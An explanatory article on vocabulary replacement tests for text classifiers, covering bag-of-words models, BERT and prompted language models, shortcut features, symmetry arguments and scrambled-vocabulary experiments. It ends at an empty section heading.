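# Vocabulary replacement tests and shallow features in text classifiers

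## How a text classifier turns words into a label

A text classifier is a program that assigns a passage one label from a fixed list. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, shops use them to sort reviews into positive and negative, and some researchers have trained them to label a described action as acceptable or morally wrong. Nearly all classifiers are trained on examples. People label a few thousand passages by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its labels mostly match theirs.

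A vocabulary replacement test measures how well a text classifier still labels texts after their words are replaced. For example, a tester might take a classifier that sorts reviews well, replace the words in the reviews with synonyms, nonsense, or words that appeared in none of its training examples, and count the correct labels again. If the classifier still works, it relies on something the replacement didn't remove, perhaps word order, small grammatical words like "not", or stored information about what the new words mean. If it stops working, it relied on the words that were replaced. This doesn't necessarily show a flaw, because words carry most of a text's meaning and a human reader would also struggle with nonsense. How informative either result is depends on how the classifier gets from words to a label.

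### From words to a score

The simplest design still in wide use is the bag-of-words classifier, which uses which words occur and ignores their order. It splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads, which in this design are whole words. The distinct words in the training examples make up its vocabulary. The classifier turns a passage into a long list of counts, one for each word in the vocabulary, and nearly all of them are zero. scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, part of the documentation for a popular programming library, illustrates the loss of word order with "This is the first document." and "Is this the first document?", which produce the same list.

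To get from counts to a label, the classifier holds one number for each word, its weight, and one constant, the bias b. It adds up:

s = b + (the sum of the weights of the words in the text)

A second formula squeezes the score s into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If p is above 0.5, the passage gets the label. This method is logistic regression, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses to introduce the subject. In a classifier of reviews, "awesome" would probably have a high positive weight and "abysmal" a very negative one.

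A toy classifier of moral judgements has the label "acceptable" and a bias of 0.2. The word "returned" has a weight of +1.5, "stole" has a weight of −2.0, and every other word has a weight of 0.

| Sentence | Score s | Probability of "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| I returned the wallet | 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7 | 0.85 |
| I stole the wallet | 0.2 − 2.0 = −1.8 | 0.14 |
| I pocketed the wallet | 0.2 | 0.55 |

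The first two labels are right. The third is wrong, on the usual reading of "pocketed", because "pocketed" is an unseen word, meaning one absent from the classifier's training data. Training of the kind Jurafsky and Martin describe starts every weight at zero and goes through the labelled examples one at a time, shifting the weights of the words in each example towards the correct label. Suppose the first example is "I returned the wallet", labelled acceptable. The probability starts at 0.5, so the error is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the weight of each word in the sentence rises by 0.05, and the weights of other words don't change. No example contained "pocketed", so its weight stayed at zero, and in practice scikit-learn drops such a word before scoring. The 0.55 therefore comes from the bias alone, and any sentence made up entirely of unseen words would get the same 0.55, whatever it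 described.

The two correct answers give little more reason to trust the classifier, because with these weights "I never returned the wallet" also gets 0.85, and "I stole a glance at the wallet" gets 0.14. The presence of "returned" is a shallow feature, meaning a surface property of the text that predicts the label without representing what the text says. One old repair is to count pairs of neighbouring words as well, so that "never returned" can have its own weight. This helps with pairs that occur in the training data, but it makes the vocabulary much larger, and the classifier still ignores unseen pairs, just as it ignores unseen words.

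### Embeddings, pretraining and prompts

Newer classifiers put more steps between the tokens and the score. The usual example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). It is old for the field, but people still use it. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) compared how well BERT, logistic regression and a method that uses decision trees reproduced experts' labels on tweets.

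BERT has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It can build a word that has no token of its own from pieces, though this works less well when the word is truly new. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. In the smaller version of BERT, the list has 768 numbers. BERT adds further numbers for the token's position to account for word order. It then passes the lists through twelve layers, each of which changes every token's list based on all the other tokens. The list for "returned" can therefore be different after "never" than after "gladly". BERT also puts a special marker at the start of every text, and the marker's final list of 768 numbers represents the whole passage.

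The last step is the linear score again, with one weight per label for each of the 768 numbers. Each of these numbers can depend on every word and on their order, whereas each weight in the bag-of-words classifier applied to a single word. The design allows BERT to use word order but doesn't require it to.

The embeddings and layers get their values in two rounds. The first, pretraining, uses large amounts of unlabelled general text. Devlin and colleagues used about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens for prediction, hid most of those, and trained the model to recover the picked tokens from the rest of the text. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another. The second round, fine-tuning, uses labelled examples of one task and adjusts all the model's numbers along with the new final weights. In the wallet example, "pocketed"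 may be missing from the fine-tuning data but have occurred many times in pretraining, near words like "stole" and "kept". Its embedding then gives the classifier some information about its meaning. For pretrained models, "unseen" therefore needs qualifying, because words are often missing from the fine-tuning data but much more rarely from the pretraining data.

A large language model can classify text without the second round of training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 a prompt containing labelled examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by one unlabelled case. The model continued the text with a label, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it is usually called "zero-shot" when the prompt contains an instruction but no examples. It is still classification, since the model scores every token in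 its vocabulary as a possible next token and the label is one of those tokens.

*The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) gave the same labelled examples to three language models and to logistic regression on six datasets. Logistic regression cannot be trained on a single example, since it has only one label to learn from, so the experimenters made it copy the label of the nearest example. A language model can attempt the task with one example or none, because pretraining has already supplied most of what it uses. However, *Large Language Models For Text Classification* (2025) reports that language models' answers varied significantly with the wording of the prompt.

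Brown and colleagues also saw prompting as a partial protection against shallow features. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can teach a model that dataset's quirks, which a prompted model can't pick up this way because it never trains on the dataset. They made an exception for quirks that are very widespread in the pretraining text. This is a big exception, since "stole", for example, goes with wrongdoing in most of what people write, and a language model could rely on that word without ever having seen a labelled example.

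### Accuracy, chance and F1

Accuracy is the share of passages that get the correct label. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of guessing. If all labels are equally common, chance is 50% with two labels, 20% with five, and under 1% with 127. When one label dominates, the sensible comparison is a classifier that always gives that label. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million tweets, of which 100 are about a company's pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but useless, because it finds none of those 100 tweets.

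F1 is the usual remedy. It combines precision (of the passages that the classifier flagged, how many it flagged rightly) and recall (of the passages it should have flagged, how many it did):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 of 1,000 described actions are wrong and a classifier flags 80, of which 60 are wrong, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. Its accuracy is 94%, but calling every action acceptable would already give 90%. With several labels, researchers often compute F1 for each label and take the plain average, called macro-F1, so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

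In *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025) compared twelve classifiers on 22 datasets using macro-F1. Their logistic regression used word counts, with less weight given to common words. They fine-tuned the large language models instead of prompting them, so the results below show how those models perform after training on the task.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | BERT | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) |
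|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, 2 labels) | 79.1 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| TREC (questions, 6 labels) | 68.7 | 87.6 | 96.1 |
| AG News (news topics, 4 labels) | 91.5 | 93.9 | 95.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum topics, 20 labels) | 89.4 | 85.4 | 90.4 |

On the news topics, counting words gets within about four points of a fine-tuned large language model. A method that cannot use word order scores over 90 on AG News, so a high score there is no evidence that a model uses it. The gap on film reviews has at least two possible sources, which the scores alone can't separate. BERT can use word order, and it also comes with embeddings for words that barely appear in the review data.

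The ranking does not hold everywhere. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025), plain logistic regression had the best average for sentiment across several languages, ahead of fine-tuned BERT and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Comparing such results requires caution because "logistic regression" refers only to the weighting step. Its inputs can be word counts or, as in *The Alchemy of Thought*, embeddings from a pretrained model.

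### Test data like the training data, and unlike it

All these scores come from passages that the classifier did not train on. Researchers usually collect one set of labelled text and split it at random, using most of it for training and the rest for testing. The two parts therefore resemble each other, even in accidental ways.

Suppose the toy classifier's data consists of a thousand sentences about wallets, each using either "returned" or "stole". A random split puts the same two verbs into the test part. The classifier scores 100%, but so would a careful human reader, so the score can't show whether the classifier has learned more than the two verbs. Adding more sentences from the same writers would not help. A sentence like "I pocketed the wallet" would, but the test part contains none. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that when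 test data comes from the same source as the training data, it is impossible to distinguish the intended rule from a "shortcut", a rule that works on that data but fails elsewhere. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left. It did very well on new pictures laid out the same way, but fell to random guessing when they moved the shapes, because it had used the location.

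The best-known case in text involves 20 Newsgroups, the dataset on which counting words beats BERT in the table above. The experiments in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) used a bag-of-words classifier that separated forum posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94.0% accuracy on the held-out part. Among the words it relied on were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. That is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the dataset but not in the task. The experimenters then collected 819 web pages on each subject, so that chance was 50%, and the classifier got 57.3%. After they removed many of the offending words by hand and retrained it, accuracy on the held-out posts dropped to 88.6% while accuracy on the web pages rose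 to 69.0%. Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by the ordinary test would have picked the worse one. (It is tempting to explain the good showing of logistic regression on 20 Newsgroups in the same way, but the benchmark scores don't settle that.)

Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, tested a narrower change than the move from forum posts to new web pages. They listed the words and phrases most typical of each label, then split the documents so that none of these appeared in both the training and test sets. Most ordinary words still appeared in both. On film reviews with two labels, logistic regression's score fell from 90.5% with a random split to 80.6%, and the score of a BiLSTM, a pre-BERT neural network that reads words in order, fell from 91.4% to 83.1%. The drops were much larger on abstracts of scientific papers with 127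 subject labels, from 65.2% to 40.6% for logistic regression and from 67.8% to 46.5% for the BiLSTM.

Both kinds of classifier relied on the listed phrases, and the one that reads words in order did so nearly as much as the one that doesn't. That reliance is not necessarily a mistake, since "optical flow" is a good sign that a paper belongs to computer vision. The BiLSTM also had an advantage, because Sachan and colleagues had prepared its embeddings on the text of both parts, including the test documents. As a remedy, they tried randomly deleting words during training, most often those with the strongest influence on learning. This raised the BiLSTM's score on the divided reviews from 83.1% to 86.0%, recovering about a third of the loss, and lowered its score on the random split by only 0.2 points.

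It is harder to define "unlike the training data" for a prompted large language model, because the pretraining text covers so much of the web and can include the test itself. Brown and colleagues found several datasets where such overlap might have inflated GPT-3's scores, and either left those results out or marked them with an asterisk. Replacing words in a test set at least produces text that is unlikely to have been on the web beforehand.

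## What a vocabulary replacement test can and cannot show

The same score on a vocabulary replacement test can be good or bad, depending on how the words were replaced. A classifier of moral judgements should keep its accuracy when "wallet" becomes "billfold". If it also keeps its accuracy when every noun and verb is replaced at random, then something other than the meaning of the text still predicts the labels.

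### The choices behind a test

A tester first decides how much to replace, from a single word, to all the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), to the whole text. Replacing only content words leaves function words such as "the", "of" and "not" in place, but testers differ on which words count as content words. Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and numerals, but not adverbs. Keeping the adverbs would matter a great deal for "I never returned the wallet", because the judgement depends on the adverb "never".

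The replacements can be synonyms, pseudowords (pronounceable strings with no meaning) or random real words. Testers often match random real words to the originals to limit side effects. If they match by part of speech, a verb replaces a verb and the sentence stays roughly grammatical. In an example from Nadolskis and colleagues, a sentence about a black dog running under a blue sky turns into "A silver table jumps under a green sea".

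Frequency matching replaces common words with other common words. In *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, Wu, Liu and Potts (2021) swapped words within each dataset's vocabulary, requiring each replacement to have a similar frequency and the same number of word pieces. Their phrase "the worst titles in recent cinematic history" became "a engaging semi is everyone dull dark" with matching and "kitsch theatrically tranquil andys loaf shorty lauper" without it. In the matched version, "the" became "a" and "in" became "is", as expected, since the most common words are mostly function words.

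Consistent replacement follows one fixed, one-to-one list. If "school" becomes "apple", it becomes "apple" every time, and no other word does. Inconsistent replacement draws a new word at each occurrence. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, compared the two on language models that worked from labelled examples in the prompt. Their reason for the comparison fits in one line. Call the text x, the correct labelling rule h and the replacement c. If c is one-to-one, it has an inverse c⁻¹, and

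h(c⁻¹(c(x))) = h(x)

so a classifier that worked out the list could still reach the right label. Inconsistent replacement has no inverse, and no number of examples would let a classifier recover the original words.

The last choice is whether to replace words in the training data as well. If only the test data change, the classifier is tested on words that its training did not prepare it for. Making the same changes to both gives it a chance to learn the new words' roles.

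The table below applies several designs to one sentence originally labeled "acceptable". The last column assumes the tester changed only the test data.

| Replacement | Result | What a good classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| None | I found a wallet and returned the wallet | Answer "acceptable" |
| One word, by a synonym | I found a billfold and returned the billfold | Keep the label |
| One word, by a word that reverses the judgement | I found a wallet and pocketed the wallet | Change the label to "wrong" |
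| Content words, by random words of the same part of speech, consistently | I painted a river and counted the river | Judge the new sentence on its own terms |
| The same, inconsistently | I painted a river and counted the ladder | Judge the new sentence on its own terms |
| Content words, by pseudowords | I plimmed a dorvet and snaded the dorvet | Report that the text determines no label |
| All words, by random words, consistently | Green under seven lamp quickly walk often lamp | Report that the text determines no label |

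Replacing words with random real ones can produce a sentence that has its own label. "I stole the wallet" might become "I painted the river", which most people would call acceptable. If the classifier also labels it acceptable, a tester who scores against the old label will count that correct answer as an error. Nonsense words create another difficulty, because most classifiers cannot report that a text determines no label. The best they can do is give each label a probability close to its overall share of the data. Their accuracy should then fall to chance, and a score well above chance suggests that a cue survived the replacement.

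For some tasks, a classifier should give the same label even after the tester replaces every word in the test data and leaves the training data unchanged. One such task is to detect whether any word occurs twice. In this task, "Green under seven lamp quickly walk often lamp" has the same label as the wallet sentence, because only repetition matters. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) studies a large family of such tasks. It proves that transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models, learn the relation from enough training data and apply it to symbols that never occurred in training. It also proves that classical fully connected networks, in which every input feeds every unit of the first layer, fail to do so.

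Moral judgement is different because replacing the words changes the task. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) points out that this happens whenever the answer relies on fixed relations between particular tokens, such as memorised associations. One such association is that "stole" describes taking something without permission, which nobody could infer from the pattern of repetitions in a sentence.

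### Tests that keep the label and tests that change it

A contrast set contains test examples made by slightly editing existing ones, usually in ways that change the correct label. For example, "I returned the wallet" might become "I never returned the wallet". Synonym tests and contrast sets catch opposite faults. A program that always answers "acceptable" looks stable on a synonym test because its answer never changes. But on pairs whose labels differ, its accuracy is 50% and it never gets both examples right. An oversensitive classifier, which changes its answer after almost any edit, could do well on the contrast set and badly on the synonym test.

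*Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) describes a more serious example of stability without knowledge. These models give every word a new random embedding for each text and keep it fixed within that text. Averaged over the random draws, a model's predictions cannot change when words are replaced consistently, so it passes that test by construction. It stores no lasting knowledge of any word, and would have to infer the role of "stole" from each text.

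A classifier may pass both kinds of test only because the edits were easy. The wallet classifier from the previous section gives weight only to "returned" and "stole". It keeps its label when "purse" replaces "wallet" and changes it when "stole" replaces "returned", so it passes both tests on those edits. It fails when the edits avoid its two words or reverse their meaning, as it did with "pocketed" and "never returned". Testers therefore need label-changing edits that leave the obvious words in place and label-preserving edits that remove them.

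The choice of edit matters for large models as well. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) measured how similarly different language models represent the same sentences. They then edited the sentences for one model of each pair, keeping many of the words but changing the interpretation. Similarity fell most after changes to logical scope, which is what words like "not" and "every" apply to, and substantially less after changes to sentence structure or to who did what to whom. They compared internal representations, not labels, so their result doesn't show which edits would cause classification errors. But it gives reason to expect that two contrast sets made with different edits could rank the same classifiers differently.

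### Why a learner without word knowledge loses nothing

If a classifier starts with no knowledge of words, consistently replacing words in both the training and the test data does not change its expected accuracy, however simple or complex the classifier is.

The wallet classifier shows why. A tester can swap the five words in its vocabulary with one another so that "I returned the wallet" becomes "wallet the stole returned" and "I stole the wallet" becomes "wallet I stole returned". The tester then trains one classifier on the original pair and another on the replaced pair, using the procedure from the previous section.

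As before, the first example raises the bias and the weights of its four words by 0.05 each. The second example contains three of those words, so their weights and the bias give it a score of 0.20 and a probability of "acceptable" of 0.55. The correct label is "wrong", so the bias and the weights of its four words fall by 0.055 each. The arithmetic is the same for both classifiers, and only the names differ.

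| Original word | Its weight after two examples | Replacement | Replacement's weight in the second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | −0.005 | wallet | −0.005 |
| returned | +0.050 | the | +0.050 |
| stole | −0.055 | I | −0.055 |
| the | −0.005 | stole | −0.005 |
| wallet | −0.005 | returned | −0.005 |

The general argument takes a few lines. Write π(v) for the replacement of word v, w for the weights of the first classifier and w′ for those of the second. The claim is that w′(π(v)) = w(v) for every word after every step. It holds at the start, when all weights are zero. If it holds before some example, then both classifiers compute the same score,

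b + (the sum of w′(π(v))) = b + (the sum of w(v))

and hence the same probability and the same error. They add the same amount to corresponding words, so the claim still holds afterwards. At the end of training "the" has the weight of +1.5 that "returned" would have had, "I" has −2.0, and "wallet the stole returned" gets 0.85. Every test text gets the same label as before. The argument doesn't need the whole vocabulary to change, since a list that exchanges only the content words is also one-to-one.

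Researchers call a learning procedure with this property equivariant. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, define it as follows. Let A(D) be the classifier that procedure A produces from training data D, and let g be the change to the inputs. Then

A(g(D))(g(x)) = A(D)(x)

for every dataset and every test input x. Neural networks usually start from random numbers instead of zeros, so two individual runs can differ. Li and colleagues require the starting weights in the first layer to be independent draws from one distribution, which means that no input has an advantage before training. The results then match on average over runs, which is why the claim concerns expected accuracy.

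Transformers need a slightly longer argument because they use word order and represent each token by an embedding. Sahasrabudhe (2025) sketches a proof in *Reversal Invariance* that exchanging tokens, along with their embeddings and matching output weights, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because no other part of the model uses token IDs. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result by following the computation layer by layer. Both results show that every model for the original text has an equally good counterpart for the replaced text, but not that training is equally likely to reach it. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) fills this gap for a simplified transformer by proving that training from a symmetric start preserves the symmetry.

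The learning procedure has this symmetry, but the trained classifier usually lacks it. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) stresses this distinction. After training, the wallet classifier treats "returned" and "stole" very differently. If the tester replaces words only in the test data, "wallet the stole returned" and "wallet I stole returned" both contain "stole" and "returned". With the bias of 0.2, both score 0.2 + 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.3, a probability of 0.43, so the classifier can no longer separate them.

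A program that counts words and ignores their order keeps all of its accuracy when words are replaced consistently in both datasets. Retained accuracy under such replacement is therefore not evidence that a classifier uses more than shallow features.

### What the drop means for a pretrained model

Pretraining breaks the symmetry, because BERT's embeddings for "stole" and "river" are not interchangeable when fine-tuning begins. Abbe and Boix-Adserà attribute the symmetry to the combination of training method, network design and starting weights. As an extreme example of the role of starting weights, they note that some functions are very hard for an ordinary network to learn from a random start, but a network whose starting weights already compute the function needs no training. For a pretrained classifier, the difference in accuracy between original text and consistently replaced text therefore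 gives some indication of how much the classifier relies on prior word knowledge. Wu and colleagues used this design for their experiments on BERT.

The difference understates the reliance if the model learns the new words' roles during fine-tuning. It can also overstate the reliance when the replacements are real words, because the model has already learned their usual meanings. When "engaging" replaces "worst" in every film review, the model starts with an embedding that suggests praise and has to overwrite it. Pseudowords avoid some of this interference, but they make the text even less like the pretraining data.

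Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, used a related gap to measure reliance on word meaning. They replaced content words at random within fine-grained parts of speech, trained separate language models on ordinary and replaced text, and tested each on text of its own kind. The gap is the difference between the two models' losses, which measure how badly they predict the next token. Some of the models started from random weights, so they had no prior word knowledge to lose. By the symmetry argument, exchanging tokens consistently would have given those models an expected gap of zero. The gap they showed must therefore have another source, probably the disruption of patterns in which words occur together, and Mita and colleagues describe it as reliance on such patterns. Randomised text is also harder for any model to predict, so comparing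 gaps between models is more informative than looking at the size of one gap.

### Relearning

A pretrained model that does well on scrambled text may draw on its pretraining, or it may relearn the words from the scrambled fine-tuning data. To distinguish these explanations, Wu and colleagues trained networks of the same design from random starting weights on the same scrambled data. Any advantage of the pretrained network over this control comes from pretraining. The opportunity to relearn words also varies a lot between tasks, since their smallest classification dataset had 3,700 training examples and their largest had 550,000.

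A prompted model can also relearn replaced words. Fang and colleagues replaced 60% of the token vocabulary in Amazon reviews and gave the reviews to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. With five labelled examples in the prompt, accuracy was 4.7 points higher under consistent than under inconsistent replacement, and with 50 examples it was 10.1 points higher. Where possible, they had picked examples containing the words replaced in the test review, which makes the replacements easier to work out. On a sentence-completion task, the difference didn't grow like this, so more examples don't always help.

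### Cues that survive the replacement

Fang and colleagues report the difference between consistent and inconsistent replacement because the unreplaced words help the model in both conditions. On the Amazon reviews, a task with two labels, Google's Gemma 2 still reached 80.8% with 20 examples under inconsistent replacement. Nobody could decode those reviews, but 40% of the vocabulary and all the punctuation remained. Consistent replacement raised the score to 85.0%. A tester who saw only the 85.0% might credit the model with deciphering the text, although it could get most of that score without doing so.

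In a September 2026 caption study, Nadolskis and colleagues found that cues survived a much more thorough replacement. They used captions of photographs to predict the brain responses of two people who had looked at those photographs. The task differs from text classification but has the same problem of leftover cues. They drew the replacement words without regard to the photograph, chose common words more often than rare ones, and excluded every content word of the original caption. Words for people, such as "man", "woman" and "child", occurred in 33% of the intact single captions and 28% of the scrambled ones. The replacement removed the link between a caption's content words and its photograph, but left the dataset's typical vocabulary nearly as common as before.

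For a classifier, those rates would change what counts as chance. Suppose the label is whether the original caption mentions a person, and the classifier just looks for words for people. On scrambled captions its answers would be roughly independent of the truth, and would agree with it in about

0.33 × 0.28 + 0.67 × 0.72 = 57%

of cases. A tester who expected 50% might mistake the other seven points for understanding.

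Text length also affects the rates. When Nadolskis and colleagues joined four captions of the same photograph, words for people occurred in 44% of the intact texts and 70% of the scrambled ones. This is probably because people describing the same photograph tend to agree on whether it shows anyone, while each scrambled caption is a separate chance for such a word to appear. If that chance is 28% per caption, at least one of four will contain such a word 73% of the time, close to the observed 70%.

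Other surviving cues did carry information about the particular photograph. The replacement preserved text length, function words and the positions of the content words. Nadolskis and colleagues counted the determiners (words such as "a" and "the") in longer, spoken descriptions and used only that count to predict responses in brain regions that react to places. The correlation was 0.14 for one person and 0.16 for the other, compared with 0.56 and 0.59 for the intact text. A count that ignores which words occurred thus reached about a quarter of the intact text's correlation. People testing classifiers can use the same method, because a classifier given only such counts is a fairer baseline than random guessing.

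### Word frequency and token count

Common words appear far more often than rare ones in pretraining text, and pretrained models tend to handle them better. Replacing common words with rare ones can therefore lower accuracy for a reason that has little to do with the task. To limit this effect, Fang and colleagues sorted tokens into ten groups by frequency and exchanged them only within a group. They used token frequencies in Wikipedia as a stand-in for those in pretraining text, which is usually not public. Wu and colleagues matched frequencies within each dataset, which is a rougher guide to frequencies in BERT's pretraining text. A classifier trained from scratch needs no such matching under consistent replacement, because each new word occurs as often as the word it replaces. But inconsistent replacement with words drawn uniformly at random makes rare words about as common as frequent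 ones in the text itself.

Rare words also tend to break into more pieces, so the text becomes longer for the model even though the number of words is the same. A model with a length limit (128 tokens in the BERT experiments of Wu and colleagues) may then lose the end of the text. The symmetry is also exact only when the tester exchanges the same tokens that the model reads. A classifier that reads "unfair" and "unkind" as pieces can learn something about both from the shared "un". If "river" and "lamp" replace them, that link disappears, and accuracy can drop even for a learner that started with no word knowledge.

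Matching fixes some of these problems but can reintroduce cues. Words of similar frequency may also have similar meanings, so "great" might replace "good" in film reviews and leave the label as easy to predict as before. Wu and colleagues checked for this by training a bag-of-words classifier on the original text and testing it on the scrambled text. Its scores dropped sharply, so their replacements had not preserved the link between words and labels.

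## Training and testing on a consistently scrambled vocabulary

On some tasks, BERT keeps most of its accuracy even after testers replace every word in both its fine-tuning data and its test data. Wu and colleagues found this in 2021, using the two kinds of replacement described in the previous section, one that matches word frequencies and one that doesn't. They fine-tuned one copy of pretrained BERT on ordinary English and another on scrambled English, then tested each on new text of its own kind. They used the same replacement list for the scrambled training and test data.

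The experiments used six datasets. SST-3 contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive, negative or neutral. Three others contain pairs of texts. In SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in MRPC, whether two sentences are paraphrases. The last two require a label for every word. In EN-EWT, the label gives the word's part of speech, and in CoNLL-2003, it shows whether the word belongs to a name and, if so, what kind of name.

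For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in order. The LSTM started with GloVe embeddings, which are pretrained but represent each word with the same list of numbers in every context. The table shows these two models' results on ordinary English only.

| Task | Guessing | Bag-of-words, English | LSTM, English | BERT, English | BERT, frequency-matched scrambling | BERT, random scrambling |
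|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-3) | .33 | .59 | .62 | .71 | .65 | .64 |
| Support or contradiction (SNLI) | .33 | .66 | .78 | .91 | .84 | .82 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | .50 | .62 | .68 | .91 | .82 | .79 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | .50 | .70 | .72 | .86 | .82 | .78 |
| Parts of speech (EN-EWT) | .09 | .65 | .85 | .97 | .86 | .81 |
| Named entities (CoNLL-2003) | .02 | .28 | .75 | .95 | .74 | .72 |

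(The scores are accuracies, except for sentiment and named entities, where they are F1 scores. On the two word-labelling tasks, the bag-of-words column is a related method that uses the letters in each word.)

On the first four tasks, BERT did better on scrambled text than the LSTM did on ordinary English. With frequency matching, it lost only 4 to 9 points. On named entities, it lost 21 points and ended up level with the LSTM. Wu and colleagues suggest that labelling single words depends more on the identity of those words. For example, "Canada" probably appeared as a place name many times in BERT's pretraining data. After scrambling, that association is attached to the wrong word, and if the replacement for "Canada" is rare in the fine-tuning data, BERT has to recognise it as a place mostly from the surrounding words.

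These scores should be compared with those of a bag-of-words classifier, not with chance. By the symmetry argument in the previous section, that classifier would score about .59 on scrambled film reviews too if it trained on them. BERT's .65 is only 6 points higher. On the three tasks with pairs of texts, its lead is 12 to 20 points.

### What the controls exclude

Wu and colleagues tested several explanations for BERT's good scores. The simplest is that the replacement didn't remove much meaning. Their bag-of-words check from the previous section rules this out, at least for similarities that a word-counting method can use. The check gave the same result for random scrambling.

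Word frequency explains little of BERT's performance on scrambled text. If BERT relied heavily on common words being replaced by other common words, random scrambling should have hurt it much more than frequency-matched scrambling, but the difference was only 1 to 4 points on the four classification tasks. Repeated runs typically varied by 1 or 2 points, so the 1-point difference on sentiment could be noise.

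A more serious possibility is that BERT relearned the words during fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues checked this by training networks of different depths from random weights and comparing each with a pretrained network cut to the same depth. On the classification tasks, the pretrained networks did better at every depth, and their advantage grew with more layers, so relearning alone doesn't explain the classification scores. On the two word-labelling tasks, the pretrained and random networks scored about the same, which suggests that BERT did relearn those tasks more or less from scratch.

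This comparison somewhat favoured pretraining, because Wu and colleagues tried seven learning rates (the size of each adjustment in training) for pretrained BERT and reported the best result, but used only one for the networks that started from random weights. They trained these networks for up to 500 passes through the data, and up to 5,000 for the small paraphrase dataset, so too little training probably didn't cause the gap.

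In another control, Wu and colleagues froze BERT's pretrained layers and trained only the final classifier. Scores on scrambled text then dropped significantly on three of the four classification tasks. This rules out the explanation that pretrained BERT already represents scrambled text usefully and only the classifier has to learn. The early layers were more useful than the late ones. On sentiment, for example, the frozen network did best when the classifier used the output of the second layer. BERT therefore needs both pretraining and further training of its layers, although Wu and colleagues add that too much training on the task reduces the benefit of pretraining.

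The LSTM's results resembled BERT's, but they did not depend on pretraining. With GloVe embeddings, the LSTM scored .57 on scrambled sentiment and .72 on scrambled SNLI, only 5 or 6 points below its scores on English. It scored .58 and .71 when Wu and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, so it had learned the scrambled words from the training data.

By the symmetry argument, an LSTM without pretrained embeddings should do equally well on English and on scrambled English, so the LSTM's scrambled scores also estimate what it would have scored on English without GloVe. On that estimate, GloVe added about 4 points on English sentiment (.62 against .58) and 15 points on English named entities (.75 against .60), and scrambling removed all of that benefit.

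Wu and colleagues suspect that size explains the difference between the two models. Their LSTM had about 1 million parameters, while even a one-layer BERT had 3.2 million, and larger models may be able to rely more on pretraining. A simpler explanation is that GloVe supplies only information about particular words, which scrambling makes useless, while BERT's pretraining also sets the layers that combine words, and those layers may still be useful when the words change.

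### What BERT might be transferring

Wu and colleagues write that their analyses don't fully explain the results. They point to two ideas from other research. One is that BERT stores detailed statistics about how words are distributed in text, beyond how often each occurs. The other is that its successive layers compress text in a way that suits classification.

They didn't test word overlap between the two texts of a pair, which is another candidate. Consistent replacement preserves this overlap completely. In one of their MRPC examples, both sentences contain "court", "stayed", "injunction", "pending" and "appeal". After frequency-matched scrambling, both contain "cents", "airways", "simon", "needs" and "economy". A reader couldn't tell what the scrambled sentences are about, but could still guess that they are paraphrases because they share many words.

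The bag-of-words classifier can't use the presence of the same word in both texts as a cue. It adds up separate weights for the words in each text, so a word that appears in both contributes only the sum of its two weights. A transformer can compare tokens directly, and BERT probably learned to do this in pretraining, when it was trained to predict whether one sentence followed another.

If overlap between the two texts matters, BERT's advantage should be smallest on sentiment, where each input is a single text. On frequency-matched scrambled text, BERT's lead over the LSTM was smallest on sentiment, at 8 points, compared with 12 on SNLI, 13 on MRPC and 20 on QNLI. This is weak evidence, because only one of the four tasks uses single texts and the two models differ in many other ways. A direct test would scramble the first and second text of each pair with different lists, which would remove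 the overlap but leave each text as learnable as before.

The answer would change what the .82 on scrambled paraphrases means. A general ability to match words across two texts is useful and doesn't depend on any particular word, so BERT must have brought it from pretraining or learned it in fine-tuning. But it is still a shallow feature, because a classifier that used only word overlap would call "The thief returned the wallet to the owner" a paraphrase of "The owner returned the wallet to the thief".

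### Scrambled examples in a prompt

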